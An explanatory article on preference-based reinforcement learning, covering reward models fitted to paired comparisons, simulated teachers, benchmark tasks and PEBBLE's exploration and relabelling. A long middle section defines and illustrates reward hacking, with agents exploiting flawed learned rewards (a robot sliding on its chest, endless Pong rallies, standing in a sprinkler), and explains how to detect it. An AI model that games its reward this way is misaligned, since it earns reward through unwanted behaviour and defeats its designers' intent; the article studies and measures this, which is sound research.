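# Preference-based reinforcement learning with few labels and imperfect simulated teachers

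## How preference-based reinforcement learning works and why labels are scarce

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to behave well when nobody has written a formula for good behaviour. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network learns from those choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and the program then practises until it scores highly. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is better known, and is now a standard way of training large language models. Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as the broader category because it also includes feedback such as corrections and natural language, but they note that researchers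 use the two names loosely.

The program that acts is the agent. At each step $t$ it receives a state $s_t$ from its environment (for a simulated robot, mostly positions and velocities) and chooses an action $a_t$, such as the forces to apply at the joints. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment then returns a number, the reward $r_t$, and the agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from that step on, with later ones counting for less:

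$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Writing the reward function is often the hard part of reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear which. If the agent is rewarded only for success, it often has nothing to learn from at first. Engineers therefore add rewards for progress, but the agent may then collect those rewards without ever succeeding. This is one form of reward exploitation, which means gaining reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. The paper proposed learning the reward from comparisons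 instead, and later methods modified this approach.

### Segments, labels and the reward model

The teacher compares segments, where a segment $\sigma$ is a run of $H$ consecutive states and actions, $(s_1, a_1), \ldots, (s_H, a_H)$. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method designed to need fewer labels, used segments of 50 steps for walking and running tasks and 10 steps for robot-arm tasks. A human teacher sees each segment as a video lasting a second or two.

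Each query shows the teacher two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. The teacher answers with a label $y$, a pair of numbers that divides the preference between them: (1, 0) if the first is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equally good. A teacher who cannot compare the two can decline to answer, and then the query adds nothing to the data. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a "tie" key and a "can't tell" key for these last two cases, and told them to use the second only when they were really confused.

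Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, even though a score out of ten would carry more information. In the simulated robot tasks, the network also learned better from comparisons than from each segment's exact total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. A clip taught the network more than a single frame did, though less per frame of video. Raters needed some time just to understand a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

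The reward model $\hat r$ is a neural network that assigns a number to each state and action. To connect it with the labels, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ depend on the summed reward of each segment:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

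Suppose the learned rewards add up to 3 over one clip and 1 over the other. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. Only the gap matters, as in chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. Totals of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, so the labels don't determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trained on it.

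Fitting the model means adjusting the network until its predictions agree with the labels, which researchers measure by the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the data set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^0, \sigma^1, y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, y(0) \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1) \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \,\big]$$

In the example, the label adds a loss of 0.13 if the teacher prefers the first clip and 2.13 if the teacher prefers the second. A tie adds 1.13, which training can reduce only to 0.69, by making the two totals equal. The loss is largest when the network gives the teacher's choice a low probability, so a single wrong label on an otherwise clear pair has a large effect on the network.

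A label constrains only the difference between the total rewards of two clips, not the rewards of individual steps. If a walking robot stumbles at step 12 and recovers by step 30, the teacher's label applies to the whole clip, and it takes many comparisons to separate the steps that led to the preference from the others in the clip. With few labels, much of how the network assigns reward to individual steps is guesswork.

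### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy, using the reward model's output in place of the missing reward. The second takes pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to the teacher. The third trains the reward model on all the labels collected so far and returns the updated model to the agent. The update changes how the agent acts, so the next queries show the teacher new behaviour.

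"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" fitted an ensemble of reward models, usually three, and averaged their predictions. It also assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, and the plain Bradley–Terry formula gives such mistakes almost zero probability.

In 2017, agents trained with 700 preference labels performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward (the benchmark's own reward function). With 1,400 labels, they performed slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave smoother guidance. Atari games took 5,500 human labels each, and the results were mixed. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no reward function, from 900 queries that took less than an hour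 of the teacher's time.

Labels have to be collected throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all before training the agent, it moved into situations the labels did not cover, where the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. Fresh labels on current behaviour corrected such problems, but they also make the method expensive.

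### On-policy and off-policy learning

An agent needs less experience if it can reuse what it has already collected. An on-policy algorithm learns only from data produced by its current policy, so after each round of improvement it discards that data and collects more. An off-policy algorithm stores every transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and keeps learning from random samples of it. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) described the best-known off-policy algorithm for simulated robots and showed that it learned faster than earlier on-policy and off-policy methods.

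Soft actor-critic, or SAC, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. (SAC also adds a bonus for varied behaviour, left out here.) For each stored transition the critic's target is

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of the next state. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. In ordinary reinforcement learning the stored $r_t$ stays correct for ever, since the environment's reward function never changes.

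In preference-based reinforcement learning, the reward model changes with every batch of labels. Suppose an early model gives a robot 0.8 for pitching forward because the few clips it has learned from happened to favour speed. Fifty labels later, it gives the same movement −0.5, but the replay buffer still holds thousands of transitions marked 0.8. The critic keeps learning from them, so the robot keeps pitching forward. An on-policy algorithm mostly avoids this problem because its data are never more than one round old. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods for that reason.

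In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues argued that an agent that needs a lot of experience also needs a lot of supervision, so using its data inefficiently wastes the teacher's time. Their method uses SAC, starting with a phase of exploration without any labels and then recomputing the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

### Why labels are scarce, and who gives them

In the 2017 experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, and each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues considered this already cheap. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 in computing for an Atari run, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns.

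That estimate holds for one agent learning one task of moderate difficulty. *PEBBLE* used a feedback budget (the total number of queries allowed) of 25,000 or 50,000 for two of the harder robot-arm tasks. Answering 50,000 queries at 3 to 5 seconds each would take a person 42 to 69 hours. Research requires even more labeling because results vary from run to run, and Lee and colleagues averaged ten runs for each curve they plotted. Even at 1,400 queries a run, ten runs would take 12 to 19 hours of watching clips for a single method on a single task.

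Labeling is also difficult. *FARPLS* (2024), which describes a tool for helping people label robot recordings, reports that viewers without robotics expertise can struggle to compare full-length runs on video. The problem persists with language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, lists the cost and complexity of collecting preferences as one of two main challenges with such data.

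Researchers who wanted to compare methods therefore replaced the person with a program. The perfect simulated teacher reads the true reward, which the agent never sees, adds it up over each segment and prefers the larger total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, define it as

$$y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } \sum_{t} r(s^0_t, a^0_t) > \sum_{t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t) \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

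A simulated teacher answers immediately and is free. Because its labels come from a known reward, researchers can also measure exactly how well the trained agent performs. They usually report the normalised return, which is the preference-trained agent's true return divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A value of 1 means the two agents perform equally well.

Many robot simulations end an episode when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling is bad even when the true reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings from their tasks and added a penalty to the true reward instead, so that the agent could learn about falling only from labels.

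It is less certain whether the program is a good substitute for a person. In the same experiments, human labels on the robot tasks ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. People did clearly better there, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer an upright robot. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the program's or slightly worse, often matching the results from 40% fewer program labels. But each human result is a single run, and one of the paper's authors gave the labels on two of the robot tasks. A perfect teacher also always picks the better clip, even when two clips are almost equally good, whereas under the Bradley–Terry formula the choice between such clips is nearly random. Lee and colleagues called it unrealistic to evaluate only with a perfect teacher, and *B-Pref* adds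 simulated teachers that are short-sighted, noisy or mistaken.

### The test tasks

Most of the experiments with few labels use two collections of simulated tasks, both built on the physics engine MuJoCo. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first. Preference researchers use three of its bodies: Walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane; Cheetah, a two-legged runner; and Quadruped, a four-legged robot added after the 2018 edition. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Cheetah's is its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1, while Walker's combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum height and forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000.

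The second collection is *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019). It has 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping a block into a hole. Each reward function combines terms for some or all of reaching, grasping and placing, on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers usually report the success rate instead of the return.

The interpretation of these results depends on which version of Meta-World was used. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that the original release adapted one task's reward function to the other tasks by removing parts of it, and that on some tasks an agent that optimised the resulting reward would still not succeed often. On those tasks, a simulated teacher using that reward would prefer the wrong behaviour even if it made no labelling errors. Lee and colleagues used a newer, normalised set of rewards in *PEBBLE*.

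## Reward model error and reward exploitation, and how each is measured

A reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons will be wrong about some behaviour. Whether this does any harm depends on which behaviour the agent reaches. Reward model error means that the reward model ranks behaviour differently from the true reward. Reward exploitation occurs only when an agent actually earns reward through unwanted behaviour.

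A reward model can be wrong about states the agent never visits. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best and C least, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so nobody watching it would notice a problem. If a change in the environment later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C instead of B.

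An agent can also fail without exploiting errors in the learned reward, because the reward gives it too little guidance. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports reward models that gave almost the same reward to different states and actions, which may make exploration hard and learning slow. Suppose a model gives a robot arm 0.41 per step for hovering near a drawer and 0.42 for pulling the handle. The model ranks the two correctly, but the bonus that SAC adds for varied behaviour could easily outweigh the 0.01 difference, and the arm may never learn to pull.

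### What counts as exploitation

Most researchers call exploitation "reward hacking", but their formal definitions differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first one. It defines a proxy, meaning any reward function that stands in for the true one, as unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It then proves that if every stochastic policy is allowed, a proxy that doesn't merely rescale the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant. Practically any reward model could therefore be exploited, but this result doesn't show whether a given agent has done so.

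Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When self-driving cars optimise it, they block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway moving but leaves the cars on the ramps stuck. The correlation requirement rules out proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and the base policy's return sets the threshold between mediocre behaviour and hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition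 and notes that it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

This threshold suits language models, which start out competent, better than robots that learn from scratch. If the base policy is a robot moving at random, an agent that exploits a flawed learned reward by shuffling along on its knees will still outperform it, so its behavior will not count as hacking under this definition.

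*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a third definition, under which hacking occurs when the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward for at least one state and action. This describes reward model error rather than exploitation, since the condition can hold for a state that no agent ever visits. The paper also averages the gap between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the policy visits, which is a better measure of exploitation. But the gap means little for a reward model whose zero point and scale are arbitrary.

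### Hand-written and learned rewards

Exploitation of a hand-written reward needs a different remedy from exploitation of a learned one. A flaw in a hand-written reward remains until somebody rewrites the function. In one of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world. The proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered, so more training makes the robot better at standing there. A learned reward tends to be wrong where labels are few, and each batch of labels changes where it is wrong. Fresh labels can therefore correct exploitation as it appears, as in the Pong example.

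In experiments with simulated teachers, an agent can exploit both errors in the learned reward model and faults in the benchmark's hand-written reward, such as those in the original Meta-World. Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the faults in the hand-written reward. If another agent trained directly on the benchmark's reward misbehaves in the same way, the fault is in the hand-written reward.

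In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) noted that an agent might score badly even when a program supplies the labels, either because the reward model fails to fit the data or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. Human teachers introduce two further causes, since they mislabel some clips and their goals can differ from the game's score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the annotator penalised dying, but the score did not.

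### A model that ranks 95 pairs out of 100 correctly

An invented example shows how a small reward model error can ruin an agent. A walking robot has 100 stored pairs of clips, each pair showing two different behaviours. The table gives the number of clips of each behaviour and the total reward per clip under the true reward and under two reward models.

| Behaviour | Clips | True reward | Model that overrates sliding | Model that gets only walking right |
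|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 60 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Shuffling | 70 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Standing still | 65 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sliding on its chest | 5 | 2 | 50 | 20 |

The model that overrates sliding ranks 95 of the 100 pairs of stored clips correctly and gets only the five that include a slide wrong. But reinforcement learning trains the robot to maximize predicted reward, and the model gives sliding a reward of 50. By the end of training, the robot slides all the time and collects a true reward of 2 per clip, less than it would get for standing still.

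The other model reverses the correct order of shuffling, standing and sliding. It ranks the 60 pairs that include walking correctly and the other 40 incorrectly. An agent that fully optimises this model walks, though in practice it might get stuck along the way, because the model rewards sliding before the agent has learned to walk. The model with 60% accuracy leads to the better agent because it correctly ranks the behaviour that earns the most reward.

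### Preference accuracy

The 95% and 60% figures are preference accuracies, meaning the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher total reward to the clip the teacher preferred. Researchers should measure this accuracy on pairs held out from training, because a large network can memorise a few hundred labels.

Holding out labeled pairs for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when labels are scarce. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the labels from the training of each network in their ensemble and used them to detect overfitting. With a budget of 100 queries, that would leave 37 test pairs per network. A model that ranks 33 of them correctly scores 89%, but its real accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to 96%. Simulated teachers remove this problem because they can label thousands of extra pairs that are used only for testing.

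The choice of test pairs matters more than their number. Pairs from the replay buffer include a lot of early behaviour, where one robot may be lying on its back while the other takes a step, and almost any reward model ranks those correctly. Two clips from the current policy are harder to rank because they usually look alike, but they cover the behaviour that the agent is about to reinforce. In the example, accuracy on stored pairs stays at 95% while the robot learns to slide. Once it mostly slides, the reward model misranks nearly every new pair that compares sliding with another behaviour. Measuring accuracy on current behaviour therefore detects the error earlier, though it can't detect errors in behaviour that the agent has yet to discover.

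Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, so confusing two almost equal walks counts as much as preferring a fall to a walk. It depends on the labels too, and if the teacher answers wrongly 10% of the time, a flawless model agrees with only 90% of the answers. With a simulated teacher, researchers can use the true reward to test against the correct ranking instead.

### Plots and correlations

Since the true reward is available in these experiments, researchers can plot the learned reward against it. Ibarz and colleagues did this with one dot for each stretch of play. If the two functions differ only in scale and offset, all the dots lie on a straight line. They plotted stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps, because a model can miss small differences from moment to moment and still be accurate over long stretches.

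In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and true rewards over time as a trained agent performed the task. These plots show whether the learned reward rises and falls at the right moments, which totals over whole clips can hide. But the teacher had been labelling this same agent's behaviour, so the plots cover the kind of behaviour on which the model has been corrected most. They can't show what reward the model would assign to behaviour that the agent has abandoned or never tried.

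A correlation reduces such a plot to one number, which doesn't show which behaviors the model scores wrongly. Over the 200 stored clips in the example, the true reward has a correlation of 0.75 with the model that overrates sliding and 0.73 with the model that gets only walking right. Yet the robot trained with the first model ends up on its chest, while the one trained with the second walks.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved how much protection a given correlation offers. Write $J(\pi, r)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, $\pi_0$ for the base policy, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and $\rho$ for the correlation there. Then

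$$\frac{J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_0, r)}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \hat r) - J(\pi_0, \hat r)}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward. On the right, the gain in learned reward has to outweigh a penalty that grows with $\chi^2$, a measure of how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Slides make up 2.5% of the stored clips, so if we treat each clip as a single step and the stored clips as the base policy, a robot that only slides has a $\chi^2$ of 1/0.025 − 1 = 39. Its learned reward rises by 2.6 standard deviations, but the penalty is 4.1, so under the formula the true reward could fall by up to 2.0 standard deviations. It actually falls by 1.8. With the same correlation, the possible loss would have been smaller if the robot had stayed closer to its stored behaviour.

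### The EPIC distance

A fair comparison of two reward functions should ignore differences that don't affect what the agent ought to do. One such difference is a constant added to the reward at every step. The labels can't determine this constant because it raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, and it doesn't change the best policy as long as all episodes have the same length. (If the robot could end an episode by falling over, a large positive constant would teach it to stay up and a large negative one to fall quickly.) Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) limited the model's output to between −1 and 1 because many reward functions fit the same labels.

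Less obviously, potential shaping can make a reward look very different from the original without changing the best policy. It assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Over a long episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did.

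Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to remove all three differences. It first converts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. Shaping that raises the potential of $s$ lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The second term similarly cancels the effect of the potential of $s'$ on the first term, and the last term removes the constant offset. For example, a reward of $c$ everywhere becomes $c + \gamma c - c - \gamma c = 0$.

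The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if the rewards depend only on the next state, converting them to standard form just subtracts a constant from each, so the distance depends only on the ordinary correlation between the original rewards.

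EPIC can detect reward errors that don't affect a trained agent's behavior. In one grid world, two rewards led to the same best route, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. The difference mattered once the floor became slippery and one route ran beside a cliff. Gleave and colleagues also proved that the EPIC distance limits how much true return an optimal agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is loose because it multiplies the distance by $16/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,600 at a discount factor of 0.99, and then by the size of the reward and a factor for poor coverage.

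In practice, the main weakness of measuring the distance between two rewards is that it can miss errors in places the sampled transitions rarely reach. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the agent has to go around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Over transitions from a random policy, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from preferences was 0.069 away. Yet agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the preference-learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Over transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, Mirage was correctly measured as further from the true reward, at 0.397 compared with 0.057 for the learned reward.

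Liang and colleagues applied EPIC to preference-based robot training, using states and actions from a random policy in the hope of wide coverage. A robot arm that moves at random seldom opens a door, so the distance they measured may give little information about the reward for opening one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also points out that EPIC's standard form requires values of the learned reward outside its training distribution, where the network's output is unreliable.

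### Normalised return and the two curves

Normalised return is the most common measure in this field and the least informative about the reward model. It compares the final behaviour of two agents, so it depends on both the quality of the learned reward and the success of the reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues describe how a good reward can score badly because the agent fails to optimise it, and how a flawed one can still score well if its errors do not matter in the test environment.

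Averaging can also conceal exploitation. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This limits the effect of outliers, but if two of the ten agents had found a way to exploit the reward, the mean would largely exclude their results.

A low normalised return alone doesn't show reward exploitation. Suppose two walking robots both end training with a true return of 300, where an agent trained on the true reward gets 1,000, so both have a normalised return of 0.3. The first reached a true return of 500 halfway through training and then fell back while its learned return kept climbing, because it found behaviour that the reward model overrates. The second never got above 300 on either measure, perhaps because its learned reward was almost flat or because the learning algorithm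 stalled.

To tell reward model error from exploitation, researchers need to track both the return under the reward model (the learned return) and the true return during training. A rising learned return with a falling true return indicates exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues found this pattern when they trained agents on finished reward models in three Atari games. If the learned return rises and the true return stays level, the agent may be pursuing something irrelevant, and researchers need to watch videos of its behaviour to find out. If neither return changes, there is no sign of exploitation, and researchers can use the same reward model to score clips from a competent agent. If these clips score much higher than the failing agent's, the reward model favoured the right behaviour but the agent failed to learn it.

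Learned return is hard to interpret when plotted over training, because the reward model changes along the way. The curve may jump only because the updated model assigns higher reward to the same behaviour. Agents from different points in training can be compared by saving copies throughout and scoring them all with one fixed reward model.

### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

The agent trained alongside the reward model is a poor test of it. New labels could correct the model whenever the agent began to exploit it, so the agent's final behaviour may be good because of earlier corrections that the final model no longer fully reflects. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore recommend freezing the reward model, training a new, randomly initialised agent on it, and measuring that agent's true return. Ibarz and colleagues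 had used the same test on Atari games, and both groups found learned rewards that failed it.

The new agent begins by acting at random, and while learning it may visit states about which the teacher answered few questions. Neural networks can assign unjustifiably high rewards to such states. The original agent may never have visited them, or may have stopped visiting them many labels earlier, but nothing steers the new agent away from them.

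How much a failure matters depends on what the reward is for. McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who only needs a robot that works in the training environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. But they argue that such a method has not really learned a reward function, and that the reward would be useless for later training a better algorithm or a different robot.

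The test requires at least one more full training run for each reward model, and several if results vary. A new agent can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a reward that gives an untrained agent no guidance, so its returns under the learned and true rewards should be plotted too. If the first agent explored before receiving any labels, the new agent should do the same. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the quality of the reward with the benefit of exploration.

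## PEBBLE: exploring before asking and relabelling past experience

PEBBLE adds unsupervised pretraining and experience relabelling to the usual training loop, and Lee and colleagues named it after these two additions. During pretraining, the agent explores before the first query. Relabelling means recomputing the stored rewards.

### Exploring before the first query

An untrained robot applies random forces to its joints. It usually falls over and twitches on the ground, so most clips of it look alike. Suppose the teacher has to compare two such clips, with total true rewards of 1.2 and 1.3 out of a possible 50. A person would probably answer "can't tell", which wastes the query. A perfect simulated teacher would choose the second clip, but the reward model would learn nothing from that choice about standing or walking. Lee and colleagues argued that methods that start from random behaviour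 therefore need many queries before the agent makes progress. Ibarz and colleagues had avoided the problem in Atari games by supplying demonstrations, which are often hard to obtain for robots.

PEBBLE instead gives the agent a reward for visiting varied states. The quantity it tries to increase is the entropy of the states,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\big[\log p(s)\big]$$

where $p(s)$ describes how often the agent visits state $s$. A robot that divides its time equally between four postures has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. If it lies on the ground 97% of the time and spends 1% in each of the other three postures, the entropy is only 0.17.

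Counting visits works for four postures but not for a real robot state, which consists of many continuous numbers and practically never recurs exactly. PEBBLE estimates the density of visits from distances instead. Draw a ball around a stored state $s_i$ and let it grow until it reaches the $k$-th nearest of the $N$ stored states. If the ball then has volume $V_i$, the density at $s_i$ is roughly $k / (N V_i)$. A large ball means that the agent has rarely been nearby. Putting the formula for the volume of a ball in $q$ dimensions into the entropy gives

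$$\widehat{\mathcal{H}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{N \,\lVert s_i - s_i^k \rVert^q \,\pi^{q/2}}{k\,\Gamma(q/2+1)} + C_k$$

where $s_i^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function (an extension of the factorial) and $C_k$ corrects a bias that depends only on $k$. For a given number of stored states, the agent's behaviour affects only the distances. Lee and colleagues therefore dropped everything else and used the log distance as the agent's reward during exploration:

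$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Researchers call such a reward intrinsic, because it comes from the agent's own experience and involves neither the task nor the teacher.

Suppose a robot's state is a single number, the tilt of its torso in radians, and the buffer holds the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. With $k = 2$, the state 0.1 is 0.1 from its second-nearest neighbour, so its reward is log 0.1, or −2.30. The state 2.0 is 1.8 from its second-nearest neighbour, so its reward is log 1.8, or 0.59. The agent therefore learns to tilt further. Once it has also visited 1.9 and 2.1, the second-nearest neighbour of 2.0 is only 0.1 away, so the reward there also drops to −2.30 and the agent has to look for other states.

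Because of the logarithm, doubling any distance adds 0.69 to the reward, so the agent gains more by spreading out many crowded states than by pushing one isolated state further away. The distance also depends on units. In a raw robot state, a joint velocity that ranges over tens of units affects the distance far more than a height that varies by half a metre, so the agent may earn this reward most easily by flailing quickly.

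Lee and colleagues adapted the idea from Liu and Abbeel's *Behavior From the Void* (2021), which used it to train agents from images. Liu and Abbeel averaged the distances to all $k$ nearest neighbours, which they found more stable, and added 1 inside the logarithm, which prevents the reward from falling to minus infinity when two stored states coincide. In the example, their formula gives 0.10 for the state 0.1 and 1.01 for the state 2.0. Liu and Abbeel measured distances between compressed representations of the images, whereas PEBBLE compares the robot's states directly.

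PEBBLE also explores for much less time, only 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes of a walking task. In one of their experiments, Liu and Abbeel let the agent explore for 5 million steps before it saw any reward for the task. PEBBLE explores mainly to produce varied clips for the first queries. Afterwards it keeps the policy and the filled replay buffer but not the critic, which has learned to predict novelty.

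### The reward model and the query schedule

Lee and colleagues used three neural networks for the reward model, rather than one, to make reward learning more stable. Each network has three layers of 256 units.

Each network ends in a tanh function, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, no behaviour can then have a learned return above 100. This limits how much the reward model can overrate a strange movement compared with walking, but it can still rank the two wrongly.

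PEBBLE queries the teacher in batches at fixed intervals. On Walker and Cheetah, Lee and colleagues used batches of 140, 70 or 40 queries every 20,000 steps, for total budgets of 1,400, 700 or 400. Ten batches used up the budget, so querying ended after about 200,000 steps. On Quadruped, the batches were half that size, so the same budgets lasted about 400,000 steps. On most of the robot-arm tasks, the teacher answered 64 queries every 2,400 steps. By default, PEBBLE chose the pairs of clips for which the reward model was least certain of the teacher's preference.

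Lee and colleagues also varied segment length on Quadruped and found that longer segments led to higher true returns than single steps. They thought that longer segments give reward learning more context. A person needs context, since a single frame doesn't show whether a leg is moving forwards or backwards. But the teacher here was a program that read the true reward exactly, and the reward model scores each step separately. A simpler explanation is that a label on two 50-step segments covers 100 transitions, while a label on two single steps covers only two.

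### Recomputing stored rewards

In the earlier robot example, the first reward model gives 0.8 for pitching forward and the corrected model gives −0.5. If the buffer holds 9,000 of these movements from before the correction and 1,000 from after it, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.67 without relabelling, because SAC samples the buffer at random. The robot could instead shuffle along upright, which earns 0.3 per step under both models. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeating a movement forever gives a return of 100 times its reward.

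| Movement and stored rewards | Average reward | Return if repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching forward, before the correction | 0.80 | 80 |
| Pitching forward, 9,000 old and 1,000 new rewards | 0.67 | 67 |
| Pitching forward, all 10,000 relabelled | −0.50 | −50 |
| Shuffling upright | 0.30 | 30 |

Without relabelling, the critic's value estimates are 67 for pitching forward and 30 for shuffling, so the policy keeps pitching forward even though the current reward model gives that movement a negative reward. The robot would have to pitch forward another 4,625 times before the average reward for that movement fell to 0.3. With relabelling, shuffling has the higher reward in the critic's training data as soon as the reward model changes.

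An error of only 1.3 in each stored reward changes the return by 130, because the critic's target, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, includes the estimated value of the next state as well as the stored reward. The critic learned that value from other stale rewards, so the errors accumulate from step to step.

Relabelling takes little computation because the replay buffer already contains the reward model's inputs. PEBBLE runs each stored state and action through the updated model and overwrites the old reward, without new simulation or teacher labels. Relabelling doesn't immediately change the critic. Its estimates still reflect the old rewards and are corrected only as it trains on the relabelled transitions.

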